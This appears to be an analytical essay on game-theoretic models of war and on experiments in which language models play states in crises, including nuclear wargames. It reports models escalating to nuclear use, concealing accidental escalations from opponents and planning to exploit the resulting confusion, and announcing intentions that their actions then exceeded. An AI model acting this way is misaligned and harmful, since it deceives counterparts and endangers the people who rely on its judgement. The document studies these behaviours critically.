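Pooling the models makes counting look more important than it is, because GPT-5 and Gemini already fought in almost every two-player game and Sonnet fought in none. Repeating the calculation for each model predicts 19.8 wars for GPT-5, 19.4 for Gemini, 17.5 for GPT-5 Mini and none for Sonnet. The total is about 57 wars in 80 games, or 71%, so counting explains only about 6 of the 16 points. Most of the remaining difference comes from Sonnet's six wars. However, Sonnet's true rate of war with two players could be as high as 14% and still produce twenty peaceful games by chance, in which case counting would predict about four wars with three players.

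The number of attackers is better evidence that behaviour changed. In the two-player games, 25 wars had one attacker and 27 had two, so 79 of 160 agents attacked (49%). In the three-player games, 14 wars had one attacker, 18 had two and 33 had three, so 149 of 240 agents attacked (62%). Adding a player would not by itself raise this percentage. All three agents attacked in 33 games, nearly twice the 18 or so that each model's two-player results would predict.

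The agents' written reasoning changed in the same direction. The share of entries about precaution or striking first rose from 27.9% with two players to 34.4% with three. Chupilkin cautions that the models generated these explanations on request and that they do not directly show how the models decided. Long peaceful games also produce more entries than games that end in the first period, so the shares overrepresent the more peaceful agents.

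In the experiment, which used one prompt and one ranking of payoffs, these language models attacked more readily when they faced two other agents. The experiment does not test Gallop's model or the 40-40-20 example, because agents could not choose whom to attack, join a war later, form an alliance or divide a prize.

When the agents knew the game would last ten periods, every game ended in war, 60 of the 80 in the first period. Several agents explained this by backward induction. In the last period neither agent has future payoffs to lose, so both attack. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth period, and so on back to the first. That argument works in the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, where play continues after an attack. Here an attack ended the game, so the best move depends on how much each outcome is worth, not just on how the outcomes rank. Suppose the four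 outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 and payoffs add up over time. An agent that attacks alone in the ninth period gets 4 more points. If both hold back and then attack each other in the tenth, it gets 3 + 2 = 5. With those numbers, restraint until the last period is an equilibrium. The models may have recognised a textbook problem and given the standard answer without checking that it applied.

Messages reduced the share of games that ended in war to 42.5%, although they were not binding. GPT-5 sometimes proposed rules, such as announcing an attack one period in advance, and in other games used its messages to announce that it was attacking. Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust. Of the 34 wars, 27 had only one attacker.

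Chupilkin attributes the improvement to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing does not fit that explanation well. Nearly all the improvement came in the first period, when the number of wars fell from 51 to 33. Agents could read each other's messages only in later periods, so the messages themselves cannot have caused that drop. Agents may have held back because they expected to communicate later, or because a prompt that mentioned messages made cooperation seem more appropriate.

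### An asset that may shift the balance of power

AI can also complicate a three-sided crisis when the dispute is over AI itself. *How does uncertainty over a critical asset…* (Feng, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, models a rising power, a smaller state that owns a valuable asset, and a third state that may protect the owner. The main example is China, Taiwan and the United States, and the asset is Taiwan's capacity to make advanced AI chips. Nobody can be sure how much AI will matter to future military power, and no state can credibly promise not to exploit it.

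The rising power makes the owner an offer. If the owner rejects it, the two go to war, and the protector decides whether to join. War destroys part of the asset, and a three-sided war destroys more, which affects the protector's decision. Suppose the owner would win 30% of the time alone and 60% of the time with help. If 80% of the asset would survive a two-sided war and 60% a three-sided one, joining raises the expected share that the owner keeps from 24% to 36%. If only 30% would survive a three-sided war, joining lowers it to 18%, and a more valuable asset then makes the protector less willing to fight.

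In the first version of the model, nobody knows how valuable the asset will become, and only the protector knows its own cost of war. The protector's public statements are not credible, because it may gain by exaggerating its resolve or by hiding it. It can sometimes be honest with the owner in private, but the rising power does not hear those messages. The rising power may therefore make a low offer, hoping the protector will stay out, and it may be wrong.

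Feng finds that a more promising asset at first makes the rising power more willing to take that gamble. The thesis concludes that an extremely important asset has the opposite effect, since the rising power would rather secure part of it than risk losing it all. That would be reassuring if AI turned out to be decisive, but the formal result is weaker. It shows that willingness to gamble rises when the asset's expected value starts low, and leaves the relationship ambiguous otherwise.

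In the second version, only the owner knows what the asset is worth. If the others already think it is probably valuable, the owner rejects any low offer regardless of the asset's actual worth, because a rejection brings the protector into the war and improves the owner's chances. The protector therefore learns nothing from a rejection and has to judge the asset's worth for itself. Feng compares this to the crisis of 1954–55, when Taiwan's Nationalist government insisted on keeping troops on islands near the Chinese coast and turned down an American offer of a blockade in exchange for moving the troops. The United States weighed its own interests and did not go to war over the islands.

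In the second version, if everyone knows what the asset is worth, the rising power offers the owner just enough to avoid war. In Gallop's model, states can fight even with full information. One important difference is that Feng's protector can join a war but cannot start one, so an offer only has to satisfy the owner. If the third player could start a war, the offer would have to satisfy it too, and there might be no offer that satisfied everyone.

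## Whether unpredictable payoffs make outcomes unpredictable

In Feng's thesis, states bargain over chip factories without knowing how much AI will matter to military power. A military AI system creates the same kind of uncertainty on a smaller scale, since a government may not know how well the system will fight or what goals it learned in training. In some models, unpredictable payoffs make the outcome unpredictable, but in others a little uncertainty makes the outcome easier to predict. Much depends on who is uncertain and whether they learn the payoffs before they choose.

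### Four kinds of uncertainty

Sometimes a payoff is random but its odds are known. Suppose an AI missile defence has stopped 80% of its targets in thousands of realistic tests. Attacking it is worth 6 to an enemy if the defence fails and −3 if it works, and restraint is worth 0. The attack is worth 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 3, or −1.2, on average, so an enemy that chooses the option with the higher average payoff will always hold back. Its choice is completely predictable, even though nobody knows whether the defence would stop any particular attack.

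A player may also be the only one who knows its payoffs, as in the earlier bargaining model with hidden costs of war. Opaque AI objectives could hide payoffs in this way. For example, a rival that sees only the hardware can't tell whether a state trained its delegate system to accept heavy losses. If the AI is an independent player, there may be no government that knows its payoffs.

If the missile defence has never faced a realistic test, nobody can estimate the payoff from attacking it. The defence might work anywhere from 20% to 90% of the time, so the attack is worth anything from 4.2 to −2.1. Economists call this ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse player gives extra weight to the worst plausible odds, and so holds back here. But the same caution can lead to war when the player is unsure what the opponent will do. In the original stag hunt, restraint is worth 4 − 3q and attack 3 − q, where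 q is the chance that the other side attacks. If q could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, restraint is worth 1.6 at worst and attack 2.2, so the cautious choice is to attack. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) therefore uses one parameter for a player's aversion to ambiguity about its opponent and a separate one for noise in the player's own choices.

Finally, players may learn their payoffs by experience. A radio operator and an enemy jammer may face each other hundreds of times, and each learns what works. Software updates make this harder because they can suddenly make the past month's lessons useless.

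### When more noise makes conflict more certain

Suppose a state's payoff from attacking is on average 1 lower than its payoff from restraint, but the difference varies with circumstances that only that state can see. The variation follows a normal distribution, and its standard deviation measures its typical size. A state attacks when the variation favours attack by more than 1. If the states' circumstances are independent, the chance that at least one state attacks is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the chance that any given state attacks and n is the number of states.

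| Standard deviation | One state attacks | At least one of three attacks | At least one of ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 40.4% | 82.2% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 66.9% | 97.5% |

With noise at a standard deviation of 0.5, a prediction of peace among ten states would be right 79% of the time. At a standard deviation of 2, a prediction of war would be right 97.5% of the time. The outcome is more predictable at the higher noise level because one attacker is enough to start a war. It is harder to predict which states will attack, since on average about three of the ten do, and any three could.

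The calculation assumes that each state sees its own circumstances before it chooses. If the states had to choose first, they would know only the average payoff from attacking, −1, and none would attack. The calculation also assumes that these circumstances vary independently. If three states bought the same software and it misjudged the situation in the same way for all of them, they would attack together or not at all. At a standard deviation of 1, the chance of any attack would fall from 40.4% to 15.9%, but every war would have three attackers.

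### Players who expect mistakes

So far no state has reacted to what the others might do. But if A thinks B may attack by mistake, A has more reason to attack as well. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) proposed the quantal response equilibrium, in which each player usually picks the better move but sometimes picks a worse one, and correctly estimates how often the others do so.

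The most common version uses the logit formula. If restraint is better than attack by D, a player attacks with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>λD</sup>).

When λ is 0, the player picks either move with equal probability. As λ grows, it becomes more likely to pick the better move, until it does so almost every time. A language model that chooses differently when it faces the same crisis twice would have a fairly low λ.

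In the stag hunt, D is 1 − 2q, so q must satisfy q = 1/(1 + e<sup>λ(1 − 2q)</sup>). When λ is 1, the only solution is 50%, and at least one of the two states attacks three times in four. When λ is 3, there are three solutions: 7%, 50% and 93%. The middle one is unstable, since a small change in expectations would push both states away from it. The chance of war is about 14% in the 7% equilibrium and over 99% in the 93% equilibrium. An analyst who knew every payoff and the exact amount of noise still couldn't say which of these two to expect. With enough noise, as when λ is 1, there is only one equilibrium, but in it each state is as likely to attack as not.

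Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that the noise can represent private influences on each player's payoffs as well as mistakes, as long as these influences are independent. Baliga and Sjöström reach a related result in their model of territorial challenges, where each state's cost of making a challenge is private. If the possible costs are spread widely enough, there is only one equilibrium, whether the game resembles a stag hunt or chicken. If each side can guess the other's cost fairly closely, or if only one side's cost is uncertain, there may be several equilibria.

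Quantal response can sometimes single out one equilibrium even when there is little noise. According to *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010), an unbroken path of equilibria leads from players tossing a coin at λ = 0 to a single Nash equilibrium as λ grows. If mutual restraint in the stag hunt were worth 5 instead of 4, the chance of attack along this path would fall from 50% to about 20% at λ = 1 and then towards zero. The payoffs used above are an exception, because neither move is better against an opponent who tosses a coin.

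Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, showed how to build statistical models of international conflict from noisy strategic choices of this kind. A good fit to the data is limited evidence for such a model, because Haile and colleagues prove that quantal response can match any pattern of behaviour in any game if the analyst may choose the noise freely. Suppose a state attacks 60% of the time even though attacking is worse by 1 on average. The model fits this behaviour perfectly if, 60% of the time, noise adds 1.5 to the payoff from attacking and, the other 40%, subtracts 2.25. This noise averages zero. A model of an AI system's errors could therefore fit every past crisis and still be useless for predicting the next one, unless tests of the system had already established the distribution of the noise.

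### Gartzke's argument and its correction

The "error term" in the title of *War Is in the Error Term* is the part of the data that a statistical model leaves unexplained. Gartzke argues that the outbreak of war belongs there because of how states use information.

When states have secrets, war begins because one of them offers the other too little. If it had any sign that its offer was too low, it would offer more. States' offers therefore already reflect what they know about each other, so only what they don't know can lead them to war. Gartzke compares a state to an archer who allows for everything predictable about the shot, so that the remaining misses are random. Share prices are similarly hard to predict because they already reflect what investors know.

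Much can still be predicted. States with no quarrel, or no means of fighting, will stay at peace, and states that can signal their resolve convincingly should fight less often. Someone who knew both sides' secrets could predict outcomes more accurately, and a company that had trained the delegates of two rival states might know those secrets.

Gartzke also gave a numerical proof in which war breaks out exactly half the time. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) corrected a mistake in it in *Testing War in the Error Term*. The proof uses the earlier demand game, with a prize of $100, even odds and a war cost of $20 to A. In the original version, A makes a demand that would leave an opponent with average costs indifferent between accepting and fighting, so half of all possible opponents fight. That overlooks A's own cost of war, which gives A a reason to demand less. The corrected chance of war follows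 the formula already given for that game. It is 30% if war could cost B up to $50, and 10% if it could cost B up to $25.

A fixed rate of 50% would have been easy to look for in a large sample of crises. The corrected rate depends on A's costs and on how B's costs are distributed, both of which are very hard to measure. Coletta and Gartzke conclude that large samples do not offer the clean test promised in the original article.

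The correction also makes war look more predictable than a coin toss. If the chance of war is 10%, always predicting peace is right nine times out of ten. Individual wars may be impossible to foresee, but their frequency can still vary with conditions an outsider can partly observe, such as how damaging fighting has become for the side making demands.

Gartzke's argument applies only to wars that arise from private information. He thought commitment problems caused few wars, because the prospect of fighting until one side is exhausted would frighten states into a bargain. If Powell is right that rapid shifts in power explain many wars, more wars should be predictable than Gartzke thought. In the earlier example of a rising state, B attacked at once even though neither side was uncertain about anything.

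### Learning that never settles

Governments go to war too rarely to learn much from trial and error, but jammers, hackers and drone operators may face the same opponents every day. If their software learns from each encounter, its behavior might eventually settle into an equilibrium or keep changing indefinitely.

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Galla and Farmer simulated two players with 50 possible moves each. They drew the payoffs at random from a normal distribution and then kept them fixed. The correlation between the players' payoffs, Γ, determined how far their interests conflicted. When Γ is −1, whatever one player wins the other loses, and when it is 0, their payoffs are unrelated.

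Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it after each round:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + average payoff of the move against the opponent's current strategy.

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e<sup>β × score</sup>. This is the logit formula with scores based on past play instead of a correct forecast. The parameter α is the rate of forgetting, and β measures how strongly the player favours moves with high scores.

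In some games both strategies settled down. In others they repeated in a cycle or became chaotic, following a fixed rule without ever repeating, so that a tiny difference at the start eventually led to very different play. Chance played no part once the computer had drawn the payoffs. In the most complicated runs, a move could be almost unused for long periods and then suddenly become common. Total payoffs were steady for a while and then fluctuated wildly, much as financial markets do. A quiet month between two systems that learn like this would be poor evidence that the next month would be quiet.

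Play tended to settle when interests were strongly opposed and memories were short, but not when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. Galla and Farmer suspect that some games are impossible to learn by any method that relies on past data, because the pattern is too complicated to extract from a realistic number of rounds.

*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2018) traces much of this instability to cycles of best replies. Suppose a radio can use channel 1 or 2 and a jammer wants to be on the same channel. The jammer follows the radio to channel 1, the radio moves to channel 2, the jammer follows, and so on. With ten moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% of random games have at least one such cycle. Pangallo and colleagues tested six learning rules, including one that anticipates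 the opponent's next move. For all six, the number of moves in cycles was a good predictor of how often play failed to settle.

Adding players makes matters worse. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that when payoffs are unrelated, p players settle on a single outcome only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. If β is 0.05, as in many of their simulations, old scores must lose at least 8% of their weight each round with two players, 12% with three and 25% with ten. Forgetting plays the same part here as the burden of weapons does in Richardson's arms race, because it damps disturbances. Each extra player is one more source of disturbance for all the others, so the group needs more damping. When interests conflict, the range of settings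 in which play settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. When interests coincide, players with long memories do settle, but on one of several outcomes depending on where they started.

These results come from one family of learning rules and from games with many moves. When there are several players, a computer can handle only small games (four moves each for five players), so the conclusion about large groups rests on an approximate calculation for games with infinitely many moves.

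When each player has few moves, adding players can have the opposite effect. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) also studies random games, but only those with at least one pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises). It considers a simple rule in which, each round, a player either switches to its best reply or, with some probability, does nothing. The random pauses can break a cycle. The paper proves that if there are many players with few moves each, this rule will certainly reach a pure equilibrium in nearly all such games, and that the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as players are added. If the number of players stays fixed and the number of moves grows, the share of games that lack the property behind this result does not shrink to zero. A companion paper, *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026),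 studies this case.

This result is less reassuring for a crisis because the proof sets no limit on how long play takes to settle, and even ten players with two moves each have 1,024 possible combinations of moves. Play in these games can also reach every pure equilibrium from any position that isn't itself an equilibrium, so if there are several, chance may decide where play ends.

None of this work models war, and real rivalries may not resemble random games. Pangallo and colleagues point to ecology, where large random food webs tend to be unstable but many real ecosystems have lasted a long time. The stag hunt and chicken have only two moves and no cycle when players take turns. Chaos seems more plausible in jamming or cyber operations, where there are many moves and the software can try them thousands of times. Even there, unpredictable tactics need not make war unpredictable, just as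 two navies might vary their patrols chaotically for years without fighting.

### How slight private doubts can select one outcome

In the stag hunt with known payoffs, both peace and war are equilibria. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that slight private uncertainty about the payoffs can remove one of these equilibria. In what they call a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player observes them with its own small error.

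Suppose both states have new AI-guided missiles, whose performance lowers an attacker's payoff by x. If the missiles perform better than expected, x is negative. Restraint is now better than attack by 1 − 2q + x. When x is above 1, restraint is better even if the other state is sure to attack. When x is below −1, attack is better even if the other state is sure to hold back. In between, if both states know x exactly, there are two equilibria.

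Now suppose each state has its own estimate of x, with a small error. A state whose estimate is just above −1 thinks the other's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher. A rival with an estimate below −1 will surely attack, so q is at least about one half, and attacking is also the better choice for this state. A state with a slightly higher estimate must then expect rivals just below it to attack, so it attacks too, and the argument repeats up to x = 0. The same reasoning applies to restraint, which is certain above 1, from there down to 0. Both states therefore attack if x is clearly below 0 and hold back if it is clearly above.

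Carlsson and van Damme proved that as the errors shrink, players in two-player games with two moves each must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose move is better against an opponent who is equally likely to make either move. Harrison writes in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* that laboratory experiments support this way of selecting an equilibrium.

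Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, apply the idea to deterrence. Two armed groups choose peace or attack in every period, and the first attack ends the peace. Let V be the value of lasting peace, F the payoff from a surprise attack, W the payoff when both attack at once, and S the payoff from being taken by surprise. If everyone knows all the payoffs, peace can last as long as V is at least F. If each group has slightly different information about the benefits of peace, it can last only if V is greater than F + W − S. Peace then depends on the fear of being surprised (W − S) as well as the temptation to attack (F), however small the differences in information.

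The table gives an example in which V is 10.

| Weapons | F | W | S | F + W − S | Can peace survive slight private doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| More destructive, especially in a surprise attack | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 11 | No |
| Devastating however the war starts | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |

If all the payoffs were known, peace would be possible in every row, and more destructive weapons would only make peace safer. With slight private doubts about the payoffs, the middle row leads to war because being caught unprepared has become so much worse. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this may help explain why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war while semi-automatic rifles fuel civil wars in Africa. Drones that could destroy an air force on the ground but could not destroy a country would probably belong in the middle row.

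In the same model, unequal strength can help keep the peace, because the timing of an attack matters less when one side is far stronger. The weaker side must still have enough weapons to deter an attack.

This model narrows the possibilities less than the missile example does. Restraint is never the better reply to a certain attack, so no chain of reasoning can start from a state that would hold back whatever its rival did, and constant attack is always an equilibrium. Peace can therefore survive private doubts when the condition holds, but it isn't guaranteed. Larger games are harder still to predict. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) shows that vanishing noise still leaves a single outcome with any number of players and moves, provided that a stronger move by one player encourages stronger moves by the others. But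 that outcome may depend on fine details of the noise, which an outside analyst would hardly know.

### Which result applies to military AI

Small private doubts select an equilibrium in a global game because the states' estimates are correlated. A state that is close to attacking knows that its rival probably is too. Two governments that watch the same new weapon perform in another country's war would be in roughly this position. If their doubts concern unrelated things, such as what each has told its own delegate to accept, a state cannot infer anything about its rival's payoff from its own. Small doubts can then leave both equilibria, as in the quantal response example with λ = 3, and only large doubts reduce them to one.

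Global games also require players to reason several steps deep about each other's thinking. Software that simply repeats what has worked does not do this, so the learning models describe it better. A single rivalry could involve both kinds of player, if cabinets reason about whether to attack while their programs learn by trial and error in the ongoing jamming and hacking.

A predictable outcome can be a bad one. In the missile example, if x is −0.5 and each state has its own slightly inaccurate estimate, both attack. If they exchanged test results and knew x exactly, an analyst could no longer predict the outcome, but peace would be possible.

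## What language models do when they play states

In the formal models, an analyst decides how often a player picks the worse move, but researchers can try to measure this in language models, which are AI systems trained on text. Since 2024, several teams have had these models play states in a crisis and recorded their choices. In one set of games, nearly every crisis went nuclear, while in another study the models picked the most aggressive option once in 720 decisions. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the crisis.

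### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created a world of eight fictional states. In each simulation, a single model played all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every state chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a second model summarised the consequences. They tested five models, ran each one ten times from each of three starting points, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

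No model's score fell significantly over the fortnight, and all five models built up their armed forces. Even in the neutral scenario, in which nobody had attacked anyone, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 10 to 26, and its score in single runs sometimes jumped by more than half in a day. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21% of its actions in the neutral scenario, or 1.2 times per simulated fortnight, since the eight states together took about 570 actions per run.

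Lamparth and colleagues compared the 214 experts who played their Taiwan wargame with teams of experts simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same scenario. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than people to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. The simulated teams hardly argued among themselves. Describing every player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to their choices, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting what a particular leader would do.

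Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Neither set different models against each other or showed how much the results depended on the rules of the game. Later studies have tried to do both.

### A nuclear crisis between two models

In February 2026 Payne published the results of a tournament among OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. The two states in the game loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and Beta has 347, but Beta has 140 army divisions against Alpha's 16.

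On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, eight of them concessions. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models read a description of each option but did not see its score. Scores ranged from −95 to 1,000. The state with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game.

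The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level option, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with an option up to three steps higher. The game revealed the accident only to the model whose choice it had replaced.

The table shows how far each model went and how often it won. The percentages are shares of each model's 14 games, counting the match against a copy of itself twice.

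| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached nuclear alerts or signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

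The study's best-known figure is that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, or 20 of the 21. This may slightly overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. Tactical use scores 450, but the menu places two threats against cities above it, at 850 and 950, so a model that threatened a city without ever firing a nuclear weapon would also count as having reached tactical use. By Payne's count, models made such threats before any nuclear use three times, so they may have used nuclear weapons in as few as 17 of the 21 games.

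Strategic nuclear war happened three times in the games, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose options scored at 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000, the score for strategic nuclear war.

### Threats, accidents and concessions

Threats seldom made an opponent retreat. Opponents chose a milder action on the next turn after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. After moves at the level of tactical use or above, Payne gives 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives the 25% figure for tactical use alone, but the paper reports it for all nuclear-level moves. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and opponents de-escalated after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats, so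 the 27% mostly reflects how rivals responded to GPT-5.2.

Payne concludes that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. The figures support only part of this. Opponents carried on or escalated after 73% of explicit threats, but those that merely carried on were not provoked. There is also no baseline for how often opponents chose a milder action when nobody had threatened them. If they did so on 25% of turns, the threats had no effect, and if they did so on 10%, the threats worked rather well. A count of retreats also misses deterrence that succeeded earlier, when a model considered an attack and decided against it.

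In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one. When models de-escalated, they used less violence instead. The most accommodating action they chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and opponents generally took them for deliberate aggression. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions raised this as an option. Some instead planned to exploit the confusion, since an accident could make them look more reckless than they were. Inadvertent escalation in these games therefore didn't require either model to judge the original event poorly, because the side that knew it was an accident kept that secret.

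Accidents also make the evidence about deception harder to interpret. Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84% of the time at low levels of violence, but at middle levels they exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust in order to exploit it, and some of Claude's written reasoning describes such a plan. But the records seem to list the action after any accident has changed it, rather than the action the model chose. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a limited nuclear campaign but was recorded as launching a strategic nuclear war, which makes an honest announcement look like deception.

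### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Claude and Gemini behaved much the same in both kinds of game, but GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. GPT-5.2's wins also rose, from none of four without a deadline to six of eight with one, but this is weaker evidence, since chance would produce a swing that large in either direction about 6% of the time.

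In one deadline scenario, mineral rights would go to whichever state held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn and chose a tactical nuclear strike, on the grounds that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won. This reasoning was sound within the game because nobody could retaliate after the final turn. Chupilkin's agents, which always went to war when they knew how many periods were left, may have reasoned similarly. A real government that used a nuclear weapon to meet a deadline would still have to deal with the enemy's response afterwards.

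The other deadline scenarios included more than a time limit. According to the instructions in one, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required decisive nuclear action. In another, the state faced the destruction of its political system, and the instructions included the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

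An earlier experiment suggests that being behind matters as well as how much time is left. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, asked five older models to coach a team in a championship game. They chose an all-out attack 0.8% of the time when the score was level and 85.6% of the time when their team was 15 points behind, with two minutes left in both cases. The attack could save at most two points, so it could not have made up the deficit, and the safe option saved just as many points on average. The models appear to have followed the familiar story of a desperate last push instead of the numbers.

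Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 learned a reluctance to escalate when OpenAI trained it on human feedback, and that imminent defeat can overcome this reluctance without removing it. GPT-5.2 did stop short of choosing total war, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets. Payne says that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Even if the explanation is wrong, a government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in slow crises would have concluded that it was cautious, and so would a rival that had watched it.

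### The same question asked five times

Most pairs of models in the tournament played a given scenario only once, so the games cannot show how much would have changed if they had played it again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) designed *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* to answer this kind of question. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, other states' nuclear programmes and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the leading role and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

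In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, made by its competitor Zhipu AI. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

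Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 gave significantly different answers on escalation. Each model also varied in its answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The rate of switching between nuclear and non-nuclear options was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which could account for some of the disagreement, although the models showed only a slight preference for any position on the list.

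DeepSeek's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 42% of prompts. DeepSeek recommended a nuclear option roughly 20% of the time, and a model that did so at random, whatever the scenario, would give mixed answers on 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> − 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 67%, of prompts. If the prompt fully determined the answer, the figure would be zero. DeepSeek falls in between, so its advice depends partly on the crisis and partly on chance.

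Averaging thousands of answers can therefore reveal differences between two models even when a single answer from either is a poor guide to its next answer. But a cabinet in a crisis might ask only once. Of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations, 78% came on prompts where it recommended something non-nuclear in another run, so asking again might well have changed the advice. A consistent model isn't necessarily restrained, either. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

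In one version of each scenario, analysts warn of a threat to national survival and some advisers favour a strategic nuclear strike. This wording raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and Pakistan's threatens early use to deter a conventional attack.

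A state whose rival relies on a commercial model could buy the same model, put it in the rival's role and ask it the same question a thousand times. The state would learn how often the model recommends each option, but not which recommendation the rival's government will receive on a given occasion. It would also have to guess the exact instructions the rival gives the model and the documents the rival's system uses.

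A model's behaviour in one area is also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

### Objectives, scores and training

In War on the Rocks, Dustin League and William Dawson describe a wargame that seems to contradict the February tournament. Language models played two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals and carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended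 in nuclear strikes.

League and Dawson propose that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They say they ran each version too few times to settle the question. Their game differed from Payne's both in its objectives and in letting players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and they do not know which difference mattered.

The rules of the February tournament make their proposal plausible. The instructions warned that a state that backed down would lose its allies or invite challenges around the world. The scoring also left the players almost nothing to bargain over, because one side's gain in territory was the other's loss, and the damage that fighting did to both armies did not count in deciding the winner. With no shared loss to avoid, there was no bargaining range. A player trying to win had no reason to make a concession, so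 the complete absence of concessions may show that the models understood the game.

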